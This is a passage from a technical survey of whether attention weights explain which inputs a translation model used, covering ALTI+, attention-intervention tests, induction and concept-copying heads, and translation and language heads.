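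They also compared ALTI+ contributions within the cross-attention step with human word alignments. The next table gives error rates for the best or next-to-last layer of the same type of German–English model, using the row for the step that produces each word.

| Measure | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% |
| Norms | 41.4% |
| Attention weights without the final source tokens | 39.3% |
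| ALTI+ contributions | 38.8% |

Plain attention weights do almost as well as ALTI+ on this test once two kinds of token are removed, so sinks probably account for most of their disadvantage. But the test can't measure everything ALTI+ does, because human alignments link words with the same meaning, and a model may legitimately rely on a different word or on its own earlier output.

### What ALTI leaves out

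Each transformer layer also contains a small network that processes every position separately, and ALTI does not account for it. This network can strengthen, weaken or transform what attention delivered, so a large contribution at one layer may have little effect by the next. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces Value Zeroing, which does account for this network. It sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's outputs change at other positions.

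ALTI also stops at the last layer's vector, before the model turns it into word probabilities. It can estimate how much *ventana* contributed to the vector from which the model predicts *finestra*, but not whether that contribution favoured *finestra* over *ventana* itself, which someone studying copying would want to know.

ALTI also misses any token whose effect is to suppress something. Such a token's vector opposes the total, and ALTI raises its negative score to zero. If the draft contained a wrong word and the Indonesian translation made the model less likely to repeat it, ALTI could give the Indonesian a score of zero.

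The method also treats the attention weights as fixed. A token can influence the output by changing where a head attends, even if it contributes little to the vector that the head produces. For example, a language label might direct attention to the draft without supplying any of the words in the output.

In decoder-only models, repeated multiplication favours early tokens, because later tokens can keep receiving from the first token but it can't receive anything from them. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias in rollout, and ALTI uses the same kind of product. In the Catalan example, adding a third layer identical to the second would raise the contribution of "window" from 0.49 to 0.68 and reduce that of *ventana* from 0.27 to 0.25. Some of this may reflect what the model does, but the product would show the same tendency whatever the tokens meant. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting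 for the number of positions that each token can receive from.

### Which inputs the errors favour

An attention sink outside the auxiliary inputs barely affects a comparison between them. If the first token of the prompt takes 80% of a head's attention, the draft and the Indonesian translation divide the remaining 20%, and whichever input had the larger share at that head still has it. But the sink makes both shares smaller, so a low share for all the inputs is not evidence that the model ignored them.

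A sink inside an input is much more serious, because all of its weight counts towards that input. The full stop at the end of the Indonesian translation could put Indonesian ahead even if the model used none of the Indonesian words. Dividing by length makes this worse for short inputs. Filtering out punctuation would remove the full stop but not an ordinary word that acts as a sink, such as *in* in the Llama 2 example. The baseline with an unrelated Indonesian sentence can help with both, as long as the token attracts attention because of its position or type rather than the sentence's meaning.

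The length of value vectors changes the ranking of inputs only if it differs from one input to another, as it might between scripts. A tokeniser could split Burmese words into many small, common pieces. If language models shorten the vectors of common tokens, as BERT does, the Burmese translation could then have shorter vectors than the Indonesian one, and the attention weights would exaggerate the role of the Burmese. Researchers can check this by reporting norms alongside weights, which requires no additional runs of the model.

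Context mixing favours the inputs that come last, because they can absorb information from everything before them, while the attention they receive is attributed entirely to them. In the Mufu prompts, the last inputs are the most closely related languages and the draft, so the bias favours the conclusion that related languages are the most useful. Neither a filter nor norms can correct this bias. ALTI can trace some of the information back to earlier inputs, but it has its own bias towards early tokens, which favours the English source. Changing the order of the inputs would show how much the attention and ALTI results depend on position.

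The residual connection affects the comparison mainly when a researcher averages over layers. Within a single layer, it doesn't favour one input over another. But attention may add a lot to the existing vector in one layer and very little in the next. If the model attends to the draft in layers where attention adds little and to the Indonesian translation in layers where it adds more, the Indonesian contributes more even when both receive equal attention overall. Lim and colleagues added up attention over the layers, which counts every layer equally.

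## Tests of whether the output depends on the attended input

Norms and ALTI estimate how much each position contributed while the model ran. A more direct test is to change the attention weights and see whether the model still produces the same output. Researchers first debated this test in 2019, mostly using text classifiers, and soon applied it to translation.

### Different weights, same prediction

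In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, mostly on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review was positive or negative. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should have two properties.

One test is whether attention weights agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Jain and Wallace used two such measures: the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change to a word's input, and the effect of deleting the word. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. For posts about hockey and baseball, the averages were only 0.05 to 0.14.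 When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 for both kinds of text. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder spread each word's information across other positions, which is context mixing in an older type of network.

The other property is that different weights should give a different prediction. If they don't, Jain and Wallace argued, the new weights explain the prediction as well as the old ones. In a negative review containing "what a waste of time", the model attended to "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the prediction essentially unchanged. For each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the weights they found were almost as different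 from the originals as two distributions can be. Randomly shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction too. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where moving attention away from a few words changed the prediction, probably because those words determine the answer.

### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but rejected the argument from altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. A typical film review has 179 tokens,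 and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same number.

They then checked whether the models needed learned attention. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on every word had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one with learned weights. When learned attention improves a model this little, changing the weights can't reveal much about the model.

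For the tasks where attention did help, they trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending differently. Its loss was

TVD(ŷ₂, ŷ₁) − λ KL(α₂ ‖ α₁)

where ŷ₁ and α₁ are the predictions and attention weights of the original model, and ŷ₂ and α₂ are those of the new one. TVD and KL both measure how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention was very different. So a trained model can reach alternative weights, as Jain and Wallace had supposed. But the same amount of change in attention altered the predictions more than it had in their text-by-text search.

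However, the original model's weights were more informative than the imitator's. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both sets to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. It scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. The original weights evidently marked words that were informative on their own. The imitator had probably learned to store the same information at other positions, where a person looking at its heatmap would not expect it.

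Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, whereas a faithful one reflects what the model's output depends on. They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, but that the results should worry anyone who treats a heatmap as the only faithful account.

### Which arguments apply to translation

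A claim that a model copies from its draft concerns faithfulness, meaning how the model actually produced its output. The Indonesian *Kesepuluh* looks so much like the Acehnese *Keupulôh* that copying would seem plausible even without attention weights, so plausibility isn't enough to support the claim.

The requirement that attention agree with other measures of importance applies equally to translation. The argument from alternative weights is somewhat weaker, because a translation model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens rather than two answers, so fewer sets of weights should leave its choice unchanged. Some evidence for this comes from tasks with an intermediate number of possible answers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention for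 question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the method may have missed such weights, so its failure doesn't prove that none exist.

An output can have several valid explanations, which matters more when a prompt contains several translations. Suppose a name appears in both the draft and the Indonesian translation. Moving attention from one to the other might leave the output unchanged because either can supply the name, yet the original weights could still correctly show which one the model used. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) raises a similar problem for classifiers. Unless researchers know which explanations are reasonable for a text, they can't tell whether very different weights are misleading or point to a second valid explanation.

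The objection to overwriting weights by hand still holds, and it also applies when the output changes. The change may happen because the new weights are unlike any the model used in training, rather than because the output depends on the attended word.

### Altered attention in a translation model

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tried the test on a recurrent German–English model with a single attention layer, so each English word had one set of weights over the German sentence. They changed the weights for one output word at a time and kept the preceding words fixed, so a change could not affect anything later in the translation.

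The table gives the percentage of words that the model still produced after each change. Function words, such as "the" and "is", have little meaning of their own. Here they also include punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, and all other words are content words.

| Change to the attention weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
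| Remove the highest weight | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Keep only the most attended word | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the highest weight and make the others equal | 86% | 86% |

The model still produced the same word for 68% of function words and 21% of content words under at least one alternative set of attention weights that no longer singled out the originally most attended German word. In one sentence, it wrote "accessible" while attending mostly to the German equivalent, *verfügbar*, and still wrote it when the researchers gave *verfügbar* no weight and *alle* ("everyone") the most. Both percentages are lower bounds, because other changes to the weights might have preserved more words.

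Function words probably survive more often because the translation so far makes them easier to predict. The translation so far can't be enough on its own, though, since commas were the only function words the model still produced without any attention. The content words that survived most often include "bit", "course" and "states", which commonly complete fixed phrases such as "of course" and "United States".

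The difference between function words and content words matters for copying because a model mostly copies content words, such as names and technical terms. About 53% of all words stayed the same under at least one change, but only 21% of content words did, so the total understates how much content words depend on attention. The total was higher because function words made up 68% of the output. The most attended position was usually important for content words. Removing it changed 85% of them, and keeping only that position preserved 83%.

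This is fairly good evidence that attention can identify the source of a content word, at least in a model with one attention layer, but it doesn't show that the model copied the word. *Verfügbar* and "accessible" match only in meaning, and a test of whether the output changes wouldn't distinguish them from a name that the model had copied letter by letter.

The 21% that survived may also have depended on the attended word. The encoder processes the German sentence in both directions, so neighbouring positions can hold some of the removed word's information. Equal weights still include the word, at the same weight as every other word. Moradi and colleagues reasonably treat a surviving word as evidence that the original weights are an unreliable explanation, but it isn't evidence that the model ignored the German word.

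The model also had no auxiliary inputs. In a Mufu prompt with five auxiliary translations, a name can appear seven times, counting the English sentence and the draft. Removing the highest weight would leave six other copies, so far more than 21% of the names might survive.

### Making a model depend more on its attention

A follow-up paper, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021), defined a model's faithfulness score as the percentage of output words that change under all of the first three alterations in the table. For German–English, the score was 76% for content words and 32% for function words. For Czech–English, it was 78% and 33%.

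Further training penalized the models for giving the original word a high probability when the weights were altered. In German, this raised the score to 89% for content words and 86% for function words, without any loss of translation quality. Training the models to concentrate their attention on fewer words left the content-word score at 76% in German and lowered it to 73% in Czech, so a sharper heatmap is not necessarily more faithful.

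The score is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because it counts any change in the output as a success. A fragile model that produced a different word after every disturbance would score 100%, even if its attention fell on the wrong words. A model that could take a name from either of two inputs would score lower, even though its attention weights might correctly show which one it had used.

The 2021 study did not test transformers, whose attention heads may differ in faithfulness. The researchers expected larger models to score worse, because a decoder that is better at guessing the next word depends less on the source. This unconfirmed prediction could apply to the large language models that now receive drafts and auxiliary translations.

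### Attention and saliency in speech models

Papi and colleagues compared unmodified attention weights with the effect of changing the model's input. Their speech models are encoder-decoder transformers. One only transcribes English, while two larger ones transcribe English and Italian and translate between them.

For each output token, the researchers made one saliency map by blanking out random parts of the recording 20,000 times, and a second by doing the same to the encoder's output vectors. Comparing the maps helps to separate two possible problems with attention. If the attention weights match the second map better than the first, the encoder has probably moved information between positions before the decoder used it.

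The table gives the correlation between cross-attention, averaged over heads and layers, and each map.

| Task and model | Saliency of the recording | Saliency of the encoder output |
|---|---|---|
| English transcription, English-only model | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| English transcription, small and large models | 0.63 and 0.62 | 0.71 and 0.72 |
| Italian transcription, small and large models | 0.54 and 0.54 | 0.59 and 0.57 |
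| English to Italian, small and large models | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.66 and 0.68 |
| Italian to English, small and large models | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.52 and 0.63 |

Attention matched the encoder output better in every case, by 0.03 to 0.18, which Papi and colleagues attribute to context mixing in the encoder. But the match was far from complete, so mixing can't be the only reason attention and saliency differ.

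The paper concludes that attention captures about 50% of the relevance of the input and 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder output. These figures are correlations written as percentages, so they don't measure the share of relevance that attention captures. The usual measure of shared variation is the square of the correlation, which gives 24% to 40% for input relevance and 27% to 57% for encoder output relevance. The phrase "half explanation" in the paper's title therefore overstates the result for the input.

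The researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on correlations, in which they deleted the parts of a recording that each method ranked highest. For the English-only model, attention scored 41.2, where higher is better. The saliency map scored 52.9 when reduced to the same level of detail as attention, and 91.3 at full detail. But the saliency maps for this model took about 27 hours, while storing the attention weights took about 2.5 minutes on one processor.

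Context mixing is also a problem for text, since text encoders mix information too. With English speech as the input, the correlation with the recording in the two larger models was about 0.55 for translation and 0.63 for transcription. This suggests that attention may be a poorer guide when the output differs more from the input.

The percentages do not apply directly to translation with auxiliary inputs. A transcript follows the order of the recording, so attention and saliency both move forward through the audio, which probably raises their correlation. Translation, however, often reorders words. A recording also contains each spoken phrase only once, so the results can't show whether attention identifies the right input when several could supply the same word. None of the models was decoder-only, a design in which the auxiliary inputs can mix with one another before the model generates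 any output.

### Forcing a head to attend to a cue

Researchers can also change one attention head at a time in a transformer. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) does this in models that receive the preceding sentences as well as the one to translate. It extends a method from *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024).

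In the invented example "The moon rose early. It was red.", German needs *er* ("he") for "it" because *Mond* ("moon") is masculine. The noun in the first sentence is the context cue. To test a model, the researchers give it translations that differ only in one word, here *er*, *sie* or *es*, and check whether it assigns the highest probability to the right one. Accuracy on this test is a more sensitive measure than a score for whole translations, which one wrong pronoun hardly changes.

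The intervention sets the total weight that a head gives to the cue to a chosen value C, usually 0.99. It leaves the scores of the other tokens unchanged. If S is the sum of e raised to each of those other scores, and the cue has n tokens, each cue token gets the new score

log(C · S / (n(1 − C)))

In the softmax, the cue tokens then contribute C · S/(1 − C) to a total of S/(1 − C), so their share is C. Suppose a head gives the cue a weight of 0.10 and two other tokens 0.60 and 0.30. With C = 0.99, the other two weights shrink to about 0.007 and 0.003. With C = 0.01, they grow to 0.66 and 0.33. The other tokens keep their relative proportions, but at C = 0.99 the head gets almost nothing from them. A fall in accuracy may therefore be due to the loss of information from those tokens rather than to a harmful cue.

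The researchers studied translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian by four decoder-only models: EuroLLM 1.7B, EuroLLM 9B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. Each of their "50 phenomena" combines a model, a target language and one of four linguistic problems: gender, formality, missing verbs or noun endings. For each attention head, they considered up to ten relations, such as attention from the German pronoun to the German noun or to the English pronoun. For the target word, they used the row of attention weights at the position that predicts it.

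### The gradient shortcut

Forcing every head for every relation is slow. EuroLLM 9B has 1,344 heads, so ten relations require 13,440 tests, which take an estimated 5,824 hours of processor time for the German pronouns alone.

Mąka and colleagues used gradients to decide which heads to test. After running the model once on an example, they calculate how a small increase in each attention weight would change the loss

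max(0, P(best wrong word) − P(right word))

where P is the probability that the model assigns. The loss is zero when the model already prefers the right word, so only its mistakes count. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all heads at once. The researchers average them over the examples and rank the combinations of head and relation. They then force only the top 3% for gender and missing verbs, and the top 15% for formality and noun endings. This reduces the time for the German pronouns to about 175 hours.

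They still need the intervention because a gradient describes only a small change. When they raised a head's weight in steps from 0.01 to 0.99, the gradient for a single example could grow, shrink or change sign. To check the gradient ranking, they forced heads exhaustively in seven settings, with fewer relations for EuroLLM 9B. Average precision, which is 1 if every helpful combination ranks above all the others, was between 0.45 and 0.68, so the shortcut is useful but imperfect. It also identifies heads that would help if they attended more, so it can miss heads that the model already depends on.

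### Attention barely predicts the effect

In EuroLLM 1.7B, the correlation between a head's average attention to a relation and the change in accuracy when that attention was forced to 0.99 was about 0.05. Ranking heads by attention would therefore be almost useless for finding those that could improve the choice of pronoun.

A low correlation is partly expected, because forcing a head's weight on the cue from 0.95 to 0.99 hardly changes it, however important the head is. Lowering the weights gives better evidence. One head in EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the English pronoun when the model was about to translate it, and another attended strongly to a cue for a missing verb. The researchers forced each head's attention weight to values from 0.01 to 0.99. Accuracy did not fall significantly even at the lowest values, so it didn't depend on either head's strong attention.

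They suspect that other heads serve the same function, and they identify one that attends to the same pronoun. Lowering both at once would test this, but they report results only for single heads. García Gilabert and colleagues found comparable redundancy in PLUME when they disabled 64 heads without worsening its Spanish–Catalan translations.

The evidence for the main finding comes from two linguistic problems, gender and missing verbs. For formality and noun endings, none of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant. The researchers had no annotated cues for these two problems, so they could test only attention to the ambiguous source word.

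### Heads that attend, heads the model needs and heads that would help

These results separate three properties that a heatmap can't distinguish. A head attends to a cue if its average weight on the cue is high. The model depends on that attention if lowering the weight to 0.01 reduces accuracy. More attention would help if raising the weight to 0.99 improves accuracy.

The 2024 study tested values of both 0.01 and 0.99 on encoder-decoder models and found heads with different combinations of these properties. The table gives four examples for German pronouns, from OPUS-MT and a version of NLLB-200 that the researchers trained further on text with context.

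| Head | Attends to the cue | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, decoder self-attention | yes | falls by more than 10 points | rises by more than 5 points |
| NLLB-200, decoder layer 9, head 9 | yes | falls | no gain |
| NLLB-200, encoder layer 12, head 4 | yes | no clear change | no clear change |
| NLLB-200, decoder layer 10, head 6 | no | no clear change | rises by about 3 points |

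Changing the encoder head's attention to the cue has no clear effect, even though the head would look important in a heatmap. The model would choose pronouns better if the last head attended to the German noun, but that head would look irrelevant in a heatmap. Several cross-attention heads in OPUS-MT also attended to the English pronoun, but only two of them affected accuracy.

If a head improves translation only after a researcher changes its attention, it can't explain what the original model did, though it may still be useful to a developer. In 2026, Mąka and colleagues trained single heads of EuroLLM 1.7B to attend more to a chosen word. Training one head to attend to the German noun raised accuracy on German pronouns by 2.7 points, almost as much as forcing its attention there, and hardly changed overall translation quality. For another head, forcing attention to the English pronoun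 added 3.6 points, but training added only 1.0.

A researcher who claims that a model copied a word from an auxiliary input needs evidence that the output depended on that input. Testing heads one at a time may not provide it. Suppose that 20 heads in Gemma 2B attend to the Indonesian *Kesepuluh* before the model writes *Keupulôh*. If any one of them can supply the form, lowering the weights in one head at a time would leave the output unchanged, even if the model had copied the word. The researcher would have to lower the weights in all 20 heads at once.

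Even then, if only the row that predicts *Keupulôh* is changed, information from *Kesepuluh* could still reach the prediction through the draft, whose positions may already contain it. Preventing this requires blocking attention to *Kesepuluh* from every later position in the prompt and the output. If the model then wrote something else, that would suggest it had used *Kesepuluh*, especially if blocking an unrelated Indonesian word in the same way left the output unchanged. The test would not show whether the model had used the word's spelling or its meaning, because blocking attention removes both.

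## Attention heads that copy and attention heads that translate

Some attention heads mainly copy tokens, while others mainly transfer meaning, so looking at heads separately may help show whether a model used a word's spelling or its meaning. Averaging over heads hides this difference, because a copying head and a translating head that attend to the same word both add to that word's share of the average attention.

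*Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention* (2019) found an early sign that heads differ in an encoder-decoder model with eight heads. At each step, the researchers took the source word that each head attended to most and checked how likely the model was to translate it next. On average, these words were about as likely as the model's fifth or sixth choice for the next word, and far more likely than random words. The heads attended to several words that could plausibly be translated next, so averaging their weights mixes the word the model was about to translate with others it did not choose.

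### How an induction head copies

The best-known copying head is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Suppose a tokeniser splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into three tokens, and a text contains the whole word once and then starts it again:

w ax wing … w

A head in an earlier layer passes information about each token to the next position, so the position of *ax* also contains the information that *w* came before it. At the second *w*, the induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to *ax* and raises the probability that *ax* comes next. After the model writes *ax*, the head attends to *wing* in the same way. This doesn't require any knowledge of birds, and it also works on random tokens.

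An induction head could account for some of the attention in the Mufu example. The Acehnese output has *Italia Keupulôh* where the Indonesian translation has *Italia Kesepuluh*. After the model wrote *Italia*, an induction head would attend to the start of *Kesepuluh* because that word follows *Italia* in the Indonesian. It would attend just as strongly to any other word in that position, useful or not. The head could also raise the probability of the first token of *Kesepuluh*, but it couldn't change *-puluh* into *-pulôh*. Nobody has tested whether Gemma 2B used such a head here.

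### Scoring token copying and concept copying

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for a second kind of induction head that transfers a whole word's meaning instead of its next token. The idea comes from research on reading, which distinguishes a route through spelling from a route through meaning. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot" because he could still access a word's meaning but not its letters.

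The researchers use activation patching to find both kinds of head. This method replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. The first run's prompt contains a series of random tokens, a word of several tokens such as "waxwing", the same random tokens again, and then *w*. In the second run, different random tokens replace everything in the first half, so the model has no earlier "waxwing" to copy. The researchers take one head's output at the last random token before the final *w* in the first run and insert it at the same place in the second.

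The concept-copying score is the average change in the probability of the word's second token, here *ax*:

P(*ax* with the inserted output) − P(*ax* without it)

The inserted output comes from the position before *w*, so *ax* is two tokens ahead. A head that raises the probability of *ax* must be passing on more than the next token. For the token-copying score, the researchers replace the word with random tokens and measure the change in the probability of the next token.

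As a check, they also measured how much each head raised the probability of the second random token. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words and names, which suggests that concept-copying heads transfer meaningful units and not just longer strings. But each head had a tiny effect on its own. The strongest concept-copying head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, so the best evidence for what these heads do comes from disabling many at once.

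The two scores identified mostly different heads. The scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", split into *window*, *p* and *ane*, token-copying heads attend to *window*, while concept-copying heads attend to *ane*, where the model has gathered information about the whole word.

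An attention share for the whole word can't distinguish heads that copy a token from heads that copy a meaning. Suppose 32 of a model's 1,024 heads copy the token, each putting 0.8 of its attention on *window*, and the other heads put none on the word. The word's share, averaged over all heads, is 0.025. If 32 other heads copy the meaning instead, each putting 0.8 on *ane*, the share is still 0.025.

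Even the position a head attends to within a word is an imperfect guide to what the head copies. In Llama-2-7B, a head's token-copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with its attention to the next token, and its concept-copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with its attention to the last token. Some heads attended to both tokens. Feucht and colleagues weighted attention by the length of the value vectors, so attention sinks probably don't explain why the correlations weren't higher.

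### What happens without each kind of head

The researchers then gave the models lists of ten words, followed by their English translations, synonyms, antonyms or capitalised versions. Two further tasks required exact repetition, one of English words and one of random tokens. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average output on unrelated text. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7B.

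| Task | Token-copying heads disabled | Concept-copying heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat random tokens | fails | little change |
| Repeat English words | little change | little change |
| Capitalise English words | little change | little change |
| Translate, or give a synonym or antonym | little change | accuracy falls |

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but disabling token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results. The division was also weaker for single-token words.

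The model could repeat English words by either route, so an exact match with an input word doesn't prove token-by-token copying. When the researchers disabled 32 token-copying heads and asked Llama-2-7B to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and other phrases moved or disappeared. Llama-3-8B, asked to repeat a Python loop, wrote a shorter version that did the same thing.

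In the translation task, Feucht and colleagues left out pairs that began with the same token in both languages, so the model couldn't score by copying that token. This also excluded many cognates, such as *doctora* in Spanish and Catalan. The task also provides little evidence about form transfer. The closest task to that is capitalisation, for which Llama-3-8B seemed to use both routes.

### Moving a meaning into another language

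If concept-copying heads transfer meaning, their output should be usable in any language. To test this, the researchers wrote two prompts, each with five examples followed by a word to translate. One prompt asked for a translation from Spanish to Italian, and the other asked for a translation of a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They took the outputs of the top concept-copying heads at the end of the Spanish–Italian prompt and inserted them at the end of the Japanese–Chinese one.

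Llama-2-7B then often translated the Spanish word into Chinese. For example, it wrote the Chinese word for "child" when the Spanish word meant "child". If the heads had passed on the spelling of the Spanish or Italian word, the output should have contained that spelling. The effect was strongest with 80 heads, about 8% of the total.

A different set of heads, called function vector heads, controlled the output language. They promote the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. When the researchers moved these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian. The two sets of heads overlapped in both Llama models, where the head with the highest concept-copying score was also the top function vector head.

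Exact copying may need more than a head that attends to the right word. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports a test that blocked the surrounding tokens from attending to a name but let the output position attend to both the name and those tokens. The model often referred to the right entity but used different tokens. On the two prompt templates that caused the most failures, the output position also attended much less to the name. So whether a model attends to a name when it writes can depend on information that other tokens collected earlier.

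### Three ways to find translation heads

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied single-word translation with prompts such as "English: cloud – 中文:", where 中文 means "Chinese". They used path patching, which changes a component's output and lets the change act along a chosen path while other components keep their original values. They took the changed values from prompts that had "Nothing" or similar wording in place of the target language. They counted a head as crucial if patching it changed the model's score for the correct word by more than 1%.

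Fewer than 5% of the heads in Llama-2-7B qualified as crucial for translation, and most of these were in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Translation directions that shared a source or target language had more than 60% of their crucial heads in common. Disabling these heads sharply reduced the accuracy of English–Chinese word translation, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than 2%. Some crucial heads attended to the source word, some to language names and colons, and some to neighbouring tokens.

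This method is biased towards heads that respond to the request for Chinese, because the altered prompts remove that request but keep the source word. It could miss a head that transfers the meaning of "cloud", since such a head could behave the same way in both prompts.

In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) used attention to look for heads that link each output token to its counterpart in the source. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes their Translation Score as the proportion of aligned output tokens for which a head's highest weight falls on the right source token. Liu, Han and colleagues found such heads in every model they studied. The heads were always a small fraction of the total and were largely the same across language pairs. Removing them made translation much worse, while removing random other heads had little effect.

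The Translation Score depends only on where the highest weight falls, so a head can score well even if most of its attention goes elsewhere. *AlignAtt4LLM*, a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking, uses the eight best heads for each language pair. In a diagnostic test, 17% of the attention from its draft output went to the source and 81% went to other parts of the prompt. The score also doesn't distinguish copying from translating. Attending to "Jamaica" before the model writes *Jamaica* raises a head's score as much as attending to "window" before it writes *finestra*.

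Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied whole-sentence translation between English and ten other languages, in both directions, using models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A normal prompt contained five example sentences with their translations and then the sentence to translate, with no instruction. They corrupted this prompt in two ways. To find language heads, they kept the example translations correct but put them in a mixture of other languages. To find what they call translation heads, they kept the target language but replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences.

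For each head, they took its average output on normal prompts, inserted it while the model processed a corrupted prompt, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token rose. They did this at the token in each sentence where the normal and corrupted prompts led to the most different predictions, though using the first token usually identified much the same heads.

Only five to ten heads, under 1% of the total, had a marked effect. The top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets) of 0.13, so about 23% of the heads in each set were also in the other. The sets are mostly separate, but they overlap more than random sets, which would share about 5%.

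The researchers also added the average outputs of these heads to a run whose prompt contained only the sentence to translate. With about 1% of each kind, Gemma-3-12B translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction, but it translated poorly with only one kind. The table compares the three approaches.

| Heads | How the researchers find them | How many | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
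| Crucial heads | Effect on a translated word when the prompt no longer names the target language | Under 5% | Word translation fails much more often |
| Token alignment heads | Highest weight falls on the matching source token | A small fraction | Translation declines sharply |
| Language heads | Restore the prediction when the examples are in the wrong languages | Under 1% | From English, the output mixes languages; into English, quality falls gradually |
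| Translation heads | Restore the prediction when the example translations are unrelated | Under 1% | From English, the model often repeats the source or translates badly; into English, quality collapses |

All three studies found that translation depends on a small set of heads, that many of these heads serve several language pairs, and that removing random heads does much less damage. But they didn't find the same heads. When Lasnier and colleagues analysed Llama-2-7B, four of the top five heads from the path-patching study were language heads, as we would expect from that method's bias. The other, which the path-patching study had ranked first, had almost no effect in their test. In a Qwen model, none of the token alignment heads were among the heads they identified.

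The term "translation heads" adds to the confusion. Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over many sentences, so the vector they added can't contain the meaning of any particular sentence. It more likely causes the rest of the network to preserve the meaning of the source, which would also explain why vectors from one translation direction worked in another. By contrast, the concept-copying heads in the dual-route study transferred the meaning of one specific word. To find out whether *Kesepuluh* contributed to *Keupulôh*, a researcher would need to examine concept-copying, token-copying or alignment heads, because the language and translation heads mainly set the task.

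### Conflicting facts in two languages

A prompt with several translations is also a prompt with several languages, and a model may have heads that favour one of them. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, looked for such heads by placing a multiplier m on each head's output. A value of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 disables it and a higher value strengthens it. For text in each language, they estimated a head's importance as the average of

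|m · ∂L/∂m|

where L is the model's prediction loss. They counted only texts for which strengthening the head would reduce the loss. This approximates the damage from disabling the head without having to disable every head in turn.

They took the top 2% of heads for each language and left out those important in all languages. Disabling the Chinese heads in Aya-23-8B raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on Chinese from 8.7 to 14.1. Disabling the same number of random heads raised it only to 8.9. Each set of heads generally mattered most for its own language.

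In one prompt from the test of conflicting facts, the researchers told a model in Chinese that Alice was a scientist and in Hindi that she was a teacher, then asked in English what she did. The model answered "teacher", but it answered "scientist" when they strengthened its Chinese heads or weakened its Hindi heads. Over several hundred prompts per language on three models, such changes raised the share of answers that matched the first text by about 10 percentage points and lowered the share that matched the second by about 12.

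Before the intervention, the models were biased towards whichever text came second, probably because it was closer to the question. A similar bias could favour the last inputs in a Mufu prompt.

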